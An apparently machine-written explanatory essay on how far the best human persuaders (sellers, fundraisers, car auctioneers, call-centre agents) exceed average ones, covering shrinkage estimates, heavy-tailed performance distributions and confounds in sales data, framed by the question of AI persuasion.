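# How far the best human persuaders exceed the average persuader

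## How persuasive skill is measured and what a gap between persuaders means

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people believe or do by talking or writing to them. Some sellers, charity fundraisers, political canvassers, negotiators and debaters get much better results than their peers. It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from skill. A canvasser who signs up twice as many donors as the person on the next street may be more persuasive, but may also have worked longer, met friendlier households or had a lucky week.

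The size of the gap matters for forecasts about AI because a wide gap between the best human persuaders and the average would suggest that persuasion leaves a lot of room for improvement, which AI might also exploit. Whether AI can beat experts or only average persuaders matters too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that if AI systems can out-persuade experts, elections, lobbying and fundraising could come to depend on access to the strongest system.

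### Output, success rate and effect

People who compare persuaders use at least three measures. Total output is the sales, donations or votes a persuader brings in over some period. The success rate is the share of encounters that succeed. The persuasive effect is how much the persuader changes an attitude or action, measured against similar people whom nobody tried to persuade.

A persuader's output depends on effort and reach as well as skill. A seller who makes 200 calls and closes 5% of them makes 10 sales, while a colleague who makes 50 calls and closes 10% makes 5. The first seller earns more commission despite being half as successful per call. Small advantages also multiply. Someone who makes 20% more calls, closes 20% more of them and sells 20% more per customer brings in 73% more revenue.

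Markets can widen the gap further. In the literature review *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd report that the top 1% of successful bestselling authors stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times longer than the median author in that group. A reader commented that these top authors and their marketing teams were probably only a little more talented than the others, but were in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Daniel and Todd agreed that talent need not explain the whole difference.

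A success rate adjusts for differences in effort, but it still counts people who would have said yes anyway. Suppose 8% of households would give to a charity with no canvasser at the door, the average canvasser gets 10% to give, and the best gets 12%. By success rate, the best canvasser is 1.2 times as good as the average. But the best adds 4 percentage points (pp) to the 8% baseline and the average adds 2, so the best is twice as good by persuasive effect. A claim that someone is "twice as persuasive" therefore means little unless we know which measure it is based on.

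Measuring a persuasive effect requires a control group, because people asked the same question twice may change their answer for reasons unrelated to persuasion. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 0–100 scale, had a text conversation, and then rated it again. Some talked to a persuader, while others had a neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation.

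### Luck, and how to subtract it

Suppose a hundred equally skilled sellers each make 50 calls, and each call has a 10% chance of ending in a sale. The mean is 5 sales, and the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean, is √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.1 sales. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the highest and lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve lie about 5 standard deviations apart on average, which puts the highest about 2.5 above the mean. So the luckiest seller closes 10 or 11 sales and looks about twice as good as the average, while the unluckiest closes one or none. The next month, the luckiest seller will most likely fall back to about 5.

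Statisticians correct for this with shrinkage, or empirical Bayes: they pull each noisy estimate towards the group mean, and pull harder when the estimate is noisier. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, set out the method in two steps. Step one estimates how much persuaders truly differ:

true variance = variance of the raw estimates − average noise variance

(The variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The square root of the true variance is the spread between persuaders, the number we mostly want. Step two adjusts each individual:

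shrunk estimate = λ × raw estimate + (1 − λ) × group mean, where λ = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

For the hundred identical sellers, the variance of the raw totals is about 4.5, and chance accounts for all of it. The true variance and λ are therefore both about zero, and everyone's estimate moves back to 5 sales.

Suppose the sellers do differ, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points around the 10% mean. A seller who closes 8 of 50 calls has a raw rate of 16%. With so few calls, λ is 0.18, and the best guess at that seller's true rate is 11.1%. If the seller had closed 160 of 1,000 calls, also 16%, λ would be 0.82 and the best guess would be 14.9%.

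Raw estimates of skill vary more than true skill does because they include noise, while shrunk estimates vary less than true skill. Hull and Kolesár illustrate this with estimates of how much each elementary school in a North Carolina district raises test scores. The raw estimates have a standard deviation of 0.121 (in units of the spread of student scores), the shrunk estimates 0.097, and the true spread is estimated at 0.109. A researcher describing how much schools or persuaders differ should report the estimate of the true spread.

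The other side effect is that shrinkage makes larger errors for people who really are exceptional, in exchange for better accuracy on average. Hull and Kolesár derive that if someone's true skill lies more than √(2 + noise variance / true variance) standard deviations from the mean, the raw estimate is more accurate on average. For our sellers with 50 calls each, that threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations. The shrunk estimate for a prodigy in the data would probably be too close to the mean, so a shrunk estimate of the human ceiling (the effect the best humans reach on a given task and audience) may well be too low.

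Dropping shrinkage creates the opposite problem, because with many noisy records, some people will look exceptional by chance. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated 318 separate estimates for human persuaders and checked whether any beat the AI. Without shrinkage, 3 did so significantly at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 16 such results if every human were exactly as good as the AI, so those 3 are no evidence that anyone was better.

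Even when sales records track skill fairly well, the top record in a large sales force usually belongs to a very good seller who isn't the most skilled one. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* covers the general case, in which the chance that one person ranks first on two imperfectly correlated quantities falls as the group grows.

### Comparable audiences

More data reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct an unfair comparison. If a manager gives the best leads to a favourite, ten thousand calls will only measure the quality of those leads more precisely. Shrinkage can't help either, because it removes noise but not bias.

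When participants are randomly assigned to persuaders, each persuader gets, on average, the same mix of people who are easy and hard to persuade. Any gap too large to be due to chance must then come from the persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to randomly assign each participant to an AI or human persuader on arrival.

Employers rarely assign customers at random, so researchers often compare persuaders who happened to face similar customers. In *Bid Takers or Market Makers?*, Lacetera, Larsen and colleagues studied auctioneers at wholesale car auctions. In one sample of 24 auctioneers, the raw standard deviation in the share of cars sold was 13.0 points. It fell to 4.9 points when they compared auctioneers working for the same sellers, and to 4.4 points when they also matched the time, the auction lane and the type of car. About two thirds of the apparent spread came from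 what the auctioneers were selling and for whom.

Noise was the smaller problem in that study. In the main sample of 60 auctioneers, using shrinkage to correct for noise cut the spread in sale probability only from 2.28 to 2.20 percentage points. It cut the spread in prices more, from about $42 to $32, because prices were noisier relative to the differences between auctioneers.

The reliability of such adjustments depends on whether the researchers observed everything that mattered, which they can sometimes check. Hull and Kolesár tested their school estimates against student places that the district had assigned more or less at random, and found no sign that the adjusted estimates were biased as forecasts. That is encouraging for schools, but it doesn't show that sales managers keep equally good records of which salespeople got the easy customers.

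### Share of variance and size of spread

Studies of persuaders often report the share of variance, which is the fraction of all variation in outcomes associated with who the persuader was. Persuaders can differ considerably even when this share is small, though readers tend to take a small share to mean that they hardly differ.

Among the sellers whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points around 10%, the seller's identity explains about 0.4% of the variance in whether a single call ends in a sale. It explains 18% of the variance in totals from 50 calls and 82% in totals from 1,000 calls. (For totals, this share equals λ.) The spread in true success rates is 2 points in all three cases, and a seller two standard deviations above the mean closes 14% of calls, 1.4 times the average.

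In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) made the same point with baseball. Using a mean batting average of .270 and a standard deviation of .025, he calculated that skill explains about a third of 1% of the variance in whether a major-league batter gets a hit in one turn at bat. The median guess among 61 graduate students and faculty in Yale's psychology department was 25%. Comparing a .320 hitter with a .220 hitter raises the share only to 1.3%, although the better hitter gets almost 50% more hits.

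Abelson's explanation was that the result of one turn at bat is mostly chance, but small differences in skill add up over a season. He listed the persuasive effects of advertising among the processes that might add up this way. A canvasser who has thousands of conversations is in a similar position, so the spread in points is a much better guide there than the share of variance in any one conversation.

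The share of variance explained can also make differences between sellers look more important than they are. If every seller's true rate lay between 9.9% and 10.1%, the seller's identity would explain most of the variance in totals after enough calls, but it still wouldn't matter much whom the firm hired.

### The shape of the distribution

Knowing the correct mean and spread of persuasive skill isn't enough to determine how far the best persuader exceeds the average, because that also depends on the shape of the distribution, especially its upper tail.

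If persuasive skill follows a bell curve, the best of n people is expected to be about (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). For 1,000 people, this comes to about 3.2. If the standard deviation of skill is 10% of the mean, the best of 1,000 should therefore be about 1.3 times as good as the average. This ratio grows very slowly with the number of people, and the best of a million should be only about 1.5 times as good as the average.

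In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, by contrast, the fraction of people above any level falls with the square of that level, so doubling the level leaves a quarter as many people above it. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives a mean of twice the minimum and an expected best of 1,000 people of about 56 times the minimum, or 28 times the mean. Rare, extremely high values raise that expectation; in half of all such groups, the best person would be below about 19 times the mean.

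The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, lies between these two, and its width determines how close it is to each. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply, as the number of calls, the success rate and the size of each sale roughly do.

| Distribution | Expected best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 10% of mean | 1.25 × mean | 1.3 × mean | 1.5 × mean |
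| Lognormal, standard deviation 10% of mean | 1.3 × mean | 1.4 × mean | 1.6 × mean |
| Lognormal, standard deviation equal to mean | 6 × mean | 11 × mean | 42 × mean |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 9 × mean | 28 × mean | 886 × mean |

A narrow lognormal is almost a bell curve, while a wide one looks much like a Pareto distribution unless the group is very large. Wide lognormals and Pareto distributions are both heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme performers are far more common, and more extreme, than under a bell curve. Daniel and Todd warn that there is rarely enough data to tell these two shapes apart, and they advise caution about extrapolating past the best performer on record. They also distinguish heavy tails from high variance. A bell curve can be wide, but a few outliers produce a large part of the total only when the tail is heavy. The top 1% of people account for 10% of all output under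 the Pareto distribution in the table, compared with about 1.3% under the bell curve. Psychologists still dispute which shape job performance follows.

The choice of measure limits how persuaders' scores can be distributed. If the average seller closes 10% of calls, the best seller can do at most ten times better, because the maximum is 100%. If an audience starts at 60 on a 100-point scale, no speaker can raise its score by more than 40 points. Revenue has no such cap, so its distribution across a sales force could have a very heavy tail even if success rates followed a narrow bell curve.

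## Sales records and the dispute over heavy tails

Much of the recent argument over how job performance is distributed goes back to O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*. They tested whether a bell curve or a Pareto distribution better fit each of 198 samples, which covered 633,263 people in total. They concluded that individual performance follows a Pareto distribution, with a small group of stars producing far more than they would under a bell curve. If this were also true of persuasion, the best persuader in a large group might be dozens of times better than the average.

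But 77% of the people in these samples were researchers, and the rest were entertainers, politicians and athletes. Politicians have to persuade voters, though the study measured how often or how long they held office, which also depends on the district and the party. On sales, O'Boyle and Aguinis cite Jacobs's 1974 argument that a small group with expertise and salesmanship dominates the selling of cars, insurance and stocks.

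### The bell curve against the Pareto

For each sample, O'Boyle and Aguinis fitted both curves and compared their chi-square values, which measure misfit. Chi-square is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over bands of scores, where "observed" is the number of people in a band and "expected" is the number the curve predicts.

The Pareto curve fitted better in all 54 academic fields and all 42 groups of entertainers, but in only 31 of the 42 groups of politicians. All 11 exceptions were samples of legislators in office on a single date rather than everyone who had served over a long period. So the shape of the distribution may depend partly on how researchers draw the sample.

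Across the academic fields, the average misfit, measured by chi-square, was about 24,000 for the Pareto curve and 44 trillion for the bell curve. Chi-square becomes huge when a curve predicts almost nobody in a range where someone actually falls. If the expected number is a trillionth of a person, a single real person adds about a trillion to the total. A misfit in the trillions therefore shows that the bell curve is wrong about the extremes, but it is little evidence of how well the Pareto curve fits.

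The counts of people are more informative. Among 25,006 authors in agriculture, a bell curve would predict about 35 with more than 9.5 articles, but 460 had 10 or more. Among the 8,976 people who had served in the US House of Representatives, it would predict at most 13 to serve more than 13 terms, but 173 did.

But a bell curve was unlikely to fit these counts well. The agriculture authors averaged 1.91 articles in the journals covered, with a standard deviation of 2.54, and a bell curve with those values would give about 23% of authors a negative number of articles. The sample also left out everyone who had published nothing in those journals. O'Boyle and Aguinis made a good case that the counts don't follow a bell curve, but their case for a Pareto distribution in particular is much weaker, because a lognormal or exponential curve could also have fit better than a bell curve.

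### How the choice of measure produces skew

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme skew may have come from the measures. They set out seven criteria that a measure should meet before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about how job performance is distributed, including that it should reflect behaviour and combine many behaviours. They define performance as what a worker does, which excludes any resulting money or prizes.

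Combining many behaviours matters because rare events produce skewed counts even among identical people. Suppose every seller averages one sale a week and only chance separates them. In a given week, about 37% sell nothing, 37% make one sale, and 2% make four or more. The skewness of these weekly counts (a measure of lopsidedness, which is zero for a symmetric curve) is 1.0. For totals over 100 weeks, it falls to 0.1, and the distribution looks like a bell curve. If those totals were still strongly skewed, this kind of chance could not be the only cause.

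Dropping the weaker performers has a similar effect. If skill follows a bell curve but everyone below the mean leaves the job, the distribution of skill among those who remain has a skewness of about 1.0. They look like a mass of ordinary workers with a few stars, even though the upper tail is as thin as before.

The two sides disagree less about the data than their papers' titles suggest. Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cumulative Advantage* that Beck and colleagues accepted that the variables in the 2012 study were far from normally distributed, but disputed whether those variables counted as performance. Aguinis and colleagues count results because firms need them to survive, and call them "productivity" to avoid the dispute over definitions.

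Neither a seller's behaviour nor their revenue is quite the right measure of persuasion. A polished pitch may change nobody's mind, and revenue includes a lot that the seller's words didn't cause.

### What the sales samples look like

The 2016 study expanded the collection to 229 datasets covering about 625,000 people. It added bank tellers, shop assistants, call-centre employees and fundraisers, but only about 800 of them, so the main findings still mostly describe other occupations. Aguinis and colleagues did publish the mean, standard deviation and maximum of every dataset, so we can look at these workers separately.

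They fit a power law to each upper tail, with the density at x proportional to x^−α. A smaller exponent α means that the curve falls more slowly, so the tail is heavier. The fraction of people above x falls as x^−(α−1), so the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 in the earlier comparison has α = 3. The p-value comes from a test of whether a power law fits, and a low value means that it fits badly.

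| Sample and measure | People | Standard deviation, % of mean | Best ÷ mean | α | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers, sales in first month | 75 | 45% | 1.8 | 6.13 | .06 |
| Bank tellers, sales in second month | 75 | 42% | 2.0 | 7.33 | .00 |
| Retail sales associates, sales in a month | 244 | 47% | 2.6 | 11.50 | .25 |
| Call centre, revenue per hour over 3 months | 219 | 90% | 4.6 | 3.46 | .28 |
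| Call centre, total revenue over 3 months | 86 | 110% | 4.2 | 19.20 | .34 |
| Call centre, number of sales over 7 weeks | 71 | 88% | 3.3 | 2.98 | .21 |
| Call centre, revenue over 7 weeks | 71 | 92% | 4.3 | 2.76 | .14 |
| Fundraising callers, revenue over 2 weeks | 101 | 148% | 9.2 | 1.85 | .00 |

(The percentages and ratios are calculated from the published figures.)

The tellers' and shop assistants' sales don't have a heavy upper tail. The tellers' sales are distributed almost symmetrically, and the shop assistants' have a longer tail at the low end than at the high end. The best sellers in these groups sold about two or two and a half times the average.

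Fundraising callers are at the other extreme. The top caller out of 101 brought in 9% of the money, close to the 10% that the top 1% produce under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2. An α of 1.85 would make the tail even heavier, with an infinite theoretical mean, but the test rejects the power law for this sample. The sample also covers only two weeks, a short period when one large gift can dominate a caller's total. In the other samples of totals, the top person's share was 6% of call-centre revenue over seven weeks, 5% over three months, and about 1% of sales among the 244 shop assistants.

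Aguinis and colleagues fit each α only to records above a cut-off, which they chose to make the power law fit best. For the 86 call-centre employees, the cut-off is 10,950 and the highest record is 13,270, so the α of 19.2 describes only a narrow range at the top of the sales force. In small samples, a high p-value is weak evidence for a power law, because there may be too few people to rule one out.

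### Between the bell curve and the power law

Neither of the 2012 candidates suits these sales figures very well. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, went back to the same 229 samples with seven candidate curves instead of two. They compared the candidates to eliminate the ones that fitted worse, and grouped the curves into four classes, each of which they tied to a process that could produce it:

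- **Pure power law:** a few people enjoy huge and unpredictable jumps in output.
- **Lognormal:** past output feeds future output, so that gains keep getting larger.
- **Exponential tail:** some people add more output than others in each period, and the totals drift apart steadily.
- **Symmetric or potentially symmetric:** something, such as a fixed procedure, keeps people's output similar.

Exponential tails were the likely dominant shape in 75% of the samples. This was a substantial retreat from the 2012 conclusion, and Aguinis was an author of both papers.

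In a plain exponential distribution, each step up by an amount equal to the mean leaves 37% as many people above. The top 1% produce 5.6% of the total, about halfway between the bell curve and the Pareto distribution in the earlier comparison. (The exponential-tail class also includes power laws that are cut off at the top, which can be more unequal than this.)

Most of the call-centre figures are close to an exponential distribution, which has a standard deviation equal to its mean. In such a distribution, the best of n people is expected to score about (ln(n) + 0.58) times the mean, which gives 6.0 times the mean for 219 people, 5.0 for 86 and 4.8 for 71. The actual leaders scored 4.6, 4.2, and 3.3 or 4.3 times the mean, all somewhat closer to the average than expected. Only the top fundraiser was much further above the average than expected, at 9.2 times the mean rather than 5.2. This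 is a rough check because it uses one person from each sample, but it gives little support to the idea that sales stars are typically dozens of times better than their colleagues.

### Sales compared with routine work

Sales output varies more than output in most other jobs. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) estimated the standard deviation of output at about 19% of the mean in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. Those figures exclude sales jobs, for which their estimates were considerably larger.

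Hunter and colleagues corrected the figures for measurement error, which inflates the apparent spread, and for range restriction, which shrinks it. Range restriction occurs because employees have already passed the employer's selection, so they differ less than applicants do. The percentages in the table of sales samples have neither correction, so the two sets of numbers are only loosely comparable.

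If output followed a bell curve, the best of 100 people would produce about 1.5 times the average in a low-complexity job and 2.2 times in a high-complexity one. Aguinis and colleagues include data on the output of 18 paper sorters. The standard deviation was 12% of the mean, and the fastest sorter produced only 1.2 times the average.

A seller's output depends partly on who the customers are and how much money they have, whereas a paper sorter's output depends mostly on the sorter. The wider spread in sales therefore doesn't necessarily mean that selling is an unusually deep skill.

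### What a sales total contains besides persuasion

Territory is the most obvious problem. A seller of farm machinery whose region has twice as many farms as a colleague's can sell about twice as much with the same pitch. As we saw with the auctioneers, comparing people who work for the same clients can remove most of an apparent gap.

Inherited accounts can distort totals even more. Suppose one seller takes over accounts that renew for $600,000 a year and wins $100,000 of new business, while a colleague starts with no accounts and wins $150,000. The first seller's total is 4.7 times as large, although the second brought in 50% more new business. If the old customers would have renewed anyway, the first seller's persuasion had almost no effect on those renewals.

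Hours and opportunities also vary a great deal. In a sample of 57 fundraising callers, the number of calls over two weeks ranged from 0 to 232, with a standard deviation of 56% of the mean. In baseball, career fielding errors by shortstops have a long upper tail, and the player with the most errors made 98, about eight times the average. To make that many errors, a player needs a lot of chances and probably has to be good enough to keep his place.

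Even when sellers work equal hours, how many sales each can make may depend on the employer. Aguinis and colleagues describe a stockbroker who needs 30 minutes to make a sale and another 30 to do the paperwork, which allows at most eight sales in an eight-hour day. With an assistant to do the paperwork, the limit rises to 16, so the broker's sales could double without any change in persuasiveness.

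Revenue also depends on the size of each sale. A $1,000 sale may take no longer than a $100 sale, so a salesperson's revenue can be far higher than their number of sales would suggest. In the seven-week call-centre sample, the person with the most sales had 3.3 times the average number, while the person with the most revenue had 4.3 times the average revenue. The top earner must have made at least 30% more per sale than the group as a whole. Some of that difference may come from persuasion, since talking customers into bigger purchases is part of the job, but it may also come from having richer customers.

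The comparison depends on which sellers the records include. Unsuccessful sellers tend to leave, which raises the average among those who stay and makes the best look less exceptional than they would among everyone who ever tried. But if the records include newcomers and people who left after a week, their tiny totals lower the average and make the veterans look better. Aguinis and colleagues deliberately included workers at all levels of experience, so their figures mix differences in experience with differences in ability.

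Chance, by contrast, probably matters little in some of these totals. The 71 call-centre employees made an average of 131 sales each, with a standard deviation of 116. If sales arrive independently, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 11 and so account for about 1% of the variance. The rest reflects real differences between the employees or their situations, and the totals don't show how much comes from each.

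### How modest advantages multiply

These influences multiply each other. Suppose a seller has a territory with 30% more potential than average, works 30% more hours, closes 30% more of the conversations and sells 30% more per customer. Output is then

1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.9 times the average.

The star seller brings in nearly three times as much revenue as an ordinary seller, but is 1.3 times as successful in each conversation, or about 1.7 times as productive if we also credit the larger sales to persuasion.

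A star seller's lead over the average seller may be larger in persuasive effect than in sales. If 8% of customers would have bought anyway, a star who closes 13% of conversations adds 5 percentage points, while an average seller who closes 10% adds 2. The star is then 2.5 times as persuasive, though the star's closing rate is only 1.3 times as high. Sales records rarely include how many people would have bought without a seller, so they can hide a large difference in persuasive effect as well as exaggerate a small one.

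The spread of output across sellers depends on whether those who are strong in one factor tend to be strong in the others. Suppose each of the four factors follows a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 30% of its mean. If the factors are independent, the standard deviation of output is 64% of the mean, and only about one seller in 2,000 is at least 30% above average on all four. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of output is 172% of the mean, and about one seller in seven reaches that level on all four. Most of the call-centre and fundraising samples have standard deviations between 64% and 172% of the mean, so differences of around 30% in each factor would be enough to produce them.

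Aguinis and colleagues report both calls and revenue per hour for a sample of 219 call-centre employees. Calls per hour were close to a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 29% of the mean, while revenue per hour had a standard deviation of 90% of its mean. If the pace of calling is unrelated to the revenue from each call, revenue per call must have a standard deviation of about 82% of its mean. Differences in calling pace therefore explain little of the variation in revenue per hour. The rest reflects success rate, deal size, the quality of the call lists and chance, and only part of it is due to persuasion.

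### Cumulative advantage or talent

One reason to expect advantages to go together is cumulative advantage, in which early success brings better opportunities, which bring more success. Aguinis and colleagues give the example of an American football receiver who catches many passes. The quarterback then throws to him more often, so his numbers rise even if he gets no faster. In sales, a good first year may bring a better territory, larger accounts and referrals from satisfied customers.

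This process can create large gaps between equally skilled sellers. In a model known in probability theory as Pólya's urn, two sellers start with one customer each, and every new customer arrives on the recommendation of an existing customer picked at random. The seller with more customers is therefore more likely to gain the next one. In the long run, every division of the market is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one seller ends up with at least three times as many customers as the other.

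With 100 equally skilled sellers, the totals settle into a nearly exponential distribution. The standard deviation is 99% of the mean, and the best seller is expected to have 5.2 times the average number of customers. The model thus produces figures similar to those for the real call centres without any differences in skill.

In this model, doing well year after year, the usual sign of talent, is not evidence of skill. Once each seller has many customers, their shares barely change, so the same people lead every year. Shrinkage would have little effect on their scores, because their lead is real and stable even though it has nothing to do with skill.

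Skill can also produce the same shape. If some sellers are consistently better than others, and their rates of selling follow an exponential distribution, their totals will too. Joo and colleagues associate exponential tails with this kind of process and lognormal tails with feedback from past output. The urn model is a counterexample to a strict pairing, since it runs entirely on feedback and still produces an exponential shape. Joo and colleagues accept that several processes may operate at once, and they try only to identify the dominant one. Even so, the shape of a sales distribution seems to be poor evidence of what produced it.

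Aguinis and colleagues tested the theory more directly by comparing kinds of work. Coders rated each of the 229 datasets on how much past output makes further output easier. A travel agent, for example, spends much less effort on a repeat booking than on winning a new client, whereas an assembly-line worker gains almost nothing from yesterday's output. Datasets with higher ratings tended to have heavier tails, as the theory predicts, but the correlation between the ratings and α was only −0.28, so the ratings account for about 8% of the variance in α.

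The jobs with high ratings also tended to have higher limits on output and to let a few people capture most of the resources. Either difference could make the tail heavier without any feedback from past success. The comparison suggests that cumulative advantage contributes to some heavy tails, but it doesn't show how much of a particular seller's lead is due to it. Talent may well have produced the early success that started the process.

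## Auctioneers and telephone sellers who face comparable customers

Sales totals don't measure how much better the best seller would do than others with the same customers. A few workplaces happen to allow something close to that comparison, because they assign customers with little regard to who will serve them. Wholesale car auctions largely do this, and some call centres do it almost completely.

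### How cars reach an auctioneer

Lacetera and colleagues followed 60 auctioneers who offered 859,239 used cars at one large American site between January 2007 and June 2013. The bidders were licensed dealers buying cars to resell. The auctioneer spent an average of 103 seconds on each car, calling out prices in a fast chant, and the car sold if the highest bid met the seller's secret minimum price. About 53% of the cars sold. The auction company earns its fees when cars sell, so it cares more about the share of cars sold than about the price.

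The site runs many lanes at once and usually assigns dealers places in them on a first-come, first-served basis. One dealer's five cars might take places 26 to 30 in lane 15, and the next dealer's three cars places 31 to 33. A lane handles 200 to 300 cars a day, and the median seller supplies only 6.4% of them. Which auctioneer gets which car is therefore partly a matter of chance, but large dealers can influence the choice of lane. They sometimes ask for a particular auctioneer, although the site's general manager tries to discourage this. Lacetera and colleagues excluded cars from rental and leasing firms because those firms often bring their own auctioneer or use the same one every week.

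The raw standard deviation in sale rates across auctioneers was 5.1 percentage points. To make the comparison fairer, controls were added in stages. The standard deviation fell to 3.8 points after controlling for who was selling the car, to 2.5 after adding the date and time of day, and to 2.3 after adding the lane. Adding the car's make, model, age, body type and mileage made almost no further difference, so unrecorded features of the cars probably don't matter much either.

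The controls removed much of the top auctioneers' apparent lead. In the raw records, the top two sold cars at a rate more than 10 percentage points above the average, about twice the lead we would expect from the best of 60 auctioneers after the controls.

### The shift-change test

Some lanes may still attract keener buyers on some days, in ways the records don't capture. To account for this, Lacetera and colleagues compared auctioneers only with others who worked the same lane on the same day, across 13,687 lane-days, while still controlling for the seller and the time of day. They could do this because two auctioneers normally share a lane, taking turns of roughly 30 or 60 minutes.

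The sale-rate estimates barely changed. The correlation between the two sets is about 0.9 (calculated from the published t-statistics), though it is only about 0.65 for prices. Both sets use the same auctions, so shared luck raises the correlation, but luck is a small part of the sale-rate estimates.

The researchers did not compare only the cars just before and just after a switch of auctioneers, because an auctioneer might hand over after a couple of disappointing cars, and the switch often coincides with a change of seller.

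### How far ahead the best auctioneer is

The published figures match those in the working paper. The *Online Appendix for "Bid Takers or Market Makers?"*, which accompanies the 2016 article, reports that one standard deviation of auctioneer performance is 2.3 percentage points in sale probability and about $42 in price, compared with a mean price of $15,141. After shrinkage, these figures are 2.2 points and $32.

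If skill follows a bell curve, the best of 60 auctioneers should be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. With a true standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, the best auctioneer would sell about 58% of cars and the average one 53%, a gap of 5.1 points, or roughly a tenth more cars. The best auctioneer's prices would be only about $74, or half a percent, above average.

A bell curve seems to fit at least the middle of the group quite well. It predicts a gap of 5.8 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the actual gap is 5.6 points. This doesn't rule out an exceptional performer at the very top.

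Lacetera and colleagues calculate that an auctioneer at the 90th percentile sells about 123 more cars a year than one at the 10th, worth $24,600 in fees. The American Economic Association's *Economists really understand auctions* (2016) puts the gap between the best and worst auctioneers at up to $25,000, but this looks like the same 10th-to-90th comparison, and the gap between the two extremes would be larger. Lacetera and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Tadelis and Zettelmeyer, in which giving buyers reliable information about a car's condition raised the chance of a sale by 6.3 percentage points, about as much as replacing a weak auctioneer with a strong one.

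The spread may be wider at a second company, where only 37% of dealers' cars sold, but the estimate from there is much less reliable than the one from the main site. The 24 auctioneers described earlier worked at this second company, and their spread was 4.4 points after controls. If accurate, that would put the best of them almost a quarter above the average. However, the sample included anyone with more than 100 cars, and with 100 cars, chance alone produces a standard error of nearly 5 points.

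### Whether the same people stay ahead

Lacetera and colleagues estimated each auctioneer's performance separately for 2007–2009 and 2010–2013. Among the 49 who worked enough in both periods, the correlation between periods was about 0.6 for sale rates and about 0.7 for speed. Auctioneers who got higher prices in the first period did not tend to get higher prices in the second, so the $32 spread in prices may not reflect a lasting skill.

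If each auctioneer's sale-rate skill had stayed constant, the correlation would have been about 0.9 despite the remaining noise. Some auctioneers must therefore have improved or declined, or their circumstances must have changed in ways the controls missed. By a rough calculation, the lasting part of the spread is slightly under 2 points, which would put the best of 60 auctioneers about 4.5 points above the average.

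People inside the company seem to recognise the same differences. Three senior auctioneers rated 41 colleagues before seeing the researchers' results, and their ratings correlated at about 0.6 with the estimated sale rates. The company also shed many auctioneers during the recession. Those who stayed had sale rates 1.5 percentage points higher than those who left, and spent 6.7 seconds less on each car.

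All 60 auctioneers had handled at least 5,000 cars, and most auctioneers in this trade have formal training, so the spread is among working professionals. People who quit auctioneering early would presumably have been much worse.

### How much of an auctioneer's work is persuasion

Auctioneers at this site rarely give dealers reasons to buy a car. They first see it a few seconds before bidding starts, while dealers can inspect it in advance. If auctioneers persuade anyone, they do it mainly through rhythm, urgency and attention to individual bidders.

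When the auction company surveyed 33 of its auctioneers, 31 said that their most important role was to create excitement, competition and urgency among buyers. One chose giving expert information and one chose persuading sellers to accept a fair price. This is fairly weak evidence. Giving information was the only other option that described a way of influencing buyers, and auctioneers may well overrate the importance of chanting because they have trained to do it.

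The sales data partly support the auctioneers' account. Auctioneers who sold more cars also got higher prices, so it is unlikely that they succeeded mainly by talking sellers into accepting less. Faster auctioneers got higher prices, with a correlation of about 0.3. They also sold slightly more cars, though that relationship was too weak to rule out chance. The general manager said that speed "puts adrenaline into the mix for the buyer."

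Similarly, in the second company's data on individual bids, auctioneers with higher sale rates drew more bids per second and pushed the price up faster. However, the total time a car spent on the block didn't predict sale rates there, and these comparisons involve at most 16 auctioneers. A high rate of bidding could also mean that more dealers wanted the car. Lacetera and colleagues raise a similar possibility for speed at the main site, where dealers short of time may prefer a fast auctioneer's lane. The auctioneer would then have more bidders without persuading any of them to pay more.

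Creating urgency to get a dealer to bid again is persuasion, but noticing a reluctant bidder's tiny hand signal and remembering who buys Hondas are different skills. The 2.2-point spread reflects all three, so the spread in persuasion alone is probably smaller.

The site also never ran cars through a lane without an auctioneer, so nobody knows how many of the 53% would have sold anyway. If a computer that only displayed the bids would sell 43%, the best auctioneer would raise the sale rate by 1.5 times as much as the average auctioneer does, although the best auctioneer's sale rate is only 1.1 times the average. Some of those extra sales may also replace sales in other lanes, because a dealer who has just bought a car in lane 15 may not need another from lane 16.

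### Telephone sellers with randomly routed calls

Call centres can offer a cleaner comparison because software can route each caller to whichever agent is free. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) studies an American company whose agents sell television, phone and internet packages to callers. The company assigned calls at random within each division, so agents in the same division faced the same mix of customers. The average agent took 62 calls a week.

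Even after shrinkage, an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th. If the logarithm of revenue per call follows a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 30% of the mean, and the best of 60 agents would bring in nearly twice the average. This 30% spread is only a third of the 90% spread in revenue per hour among the 219 call-centre employees described earlier, but the 90% also includes the effects of chance and any differences in pace and call lists.

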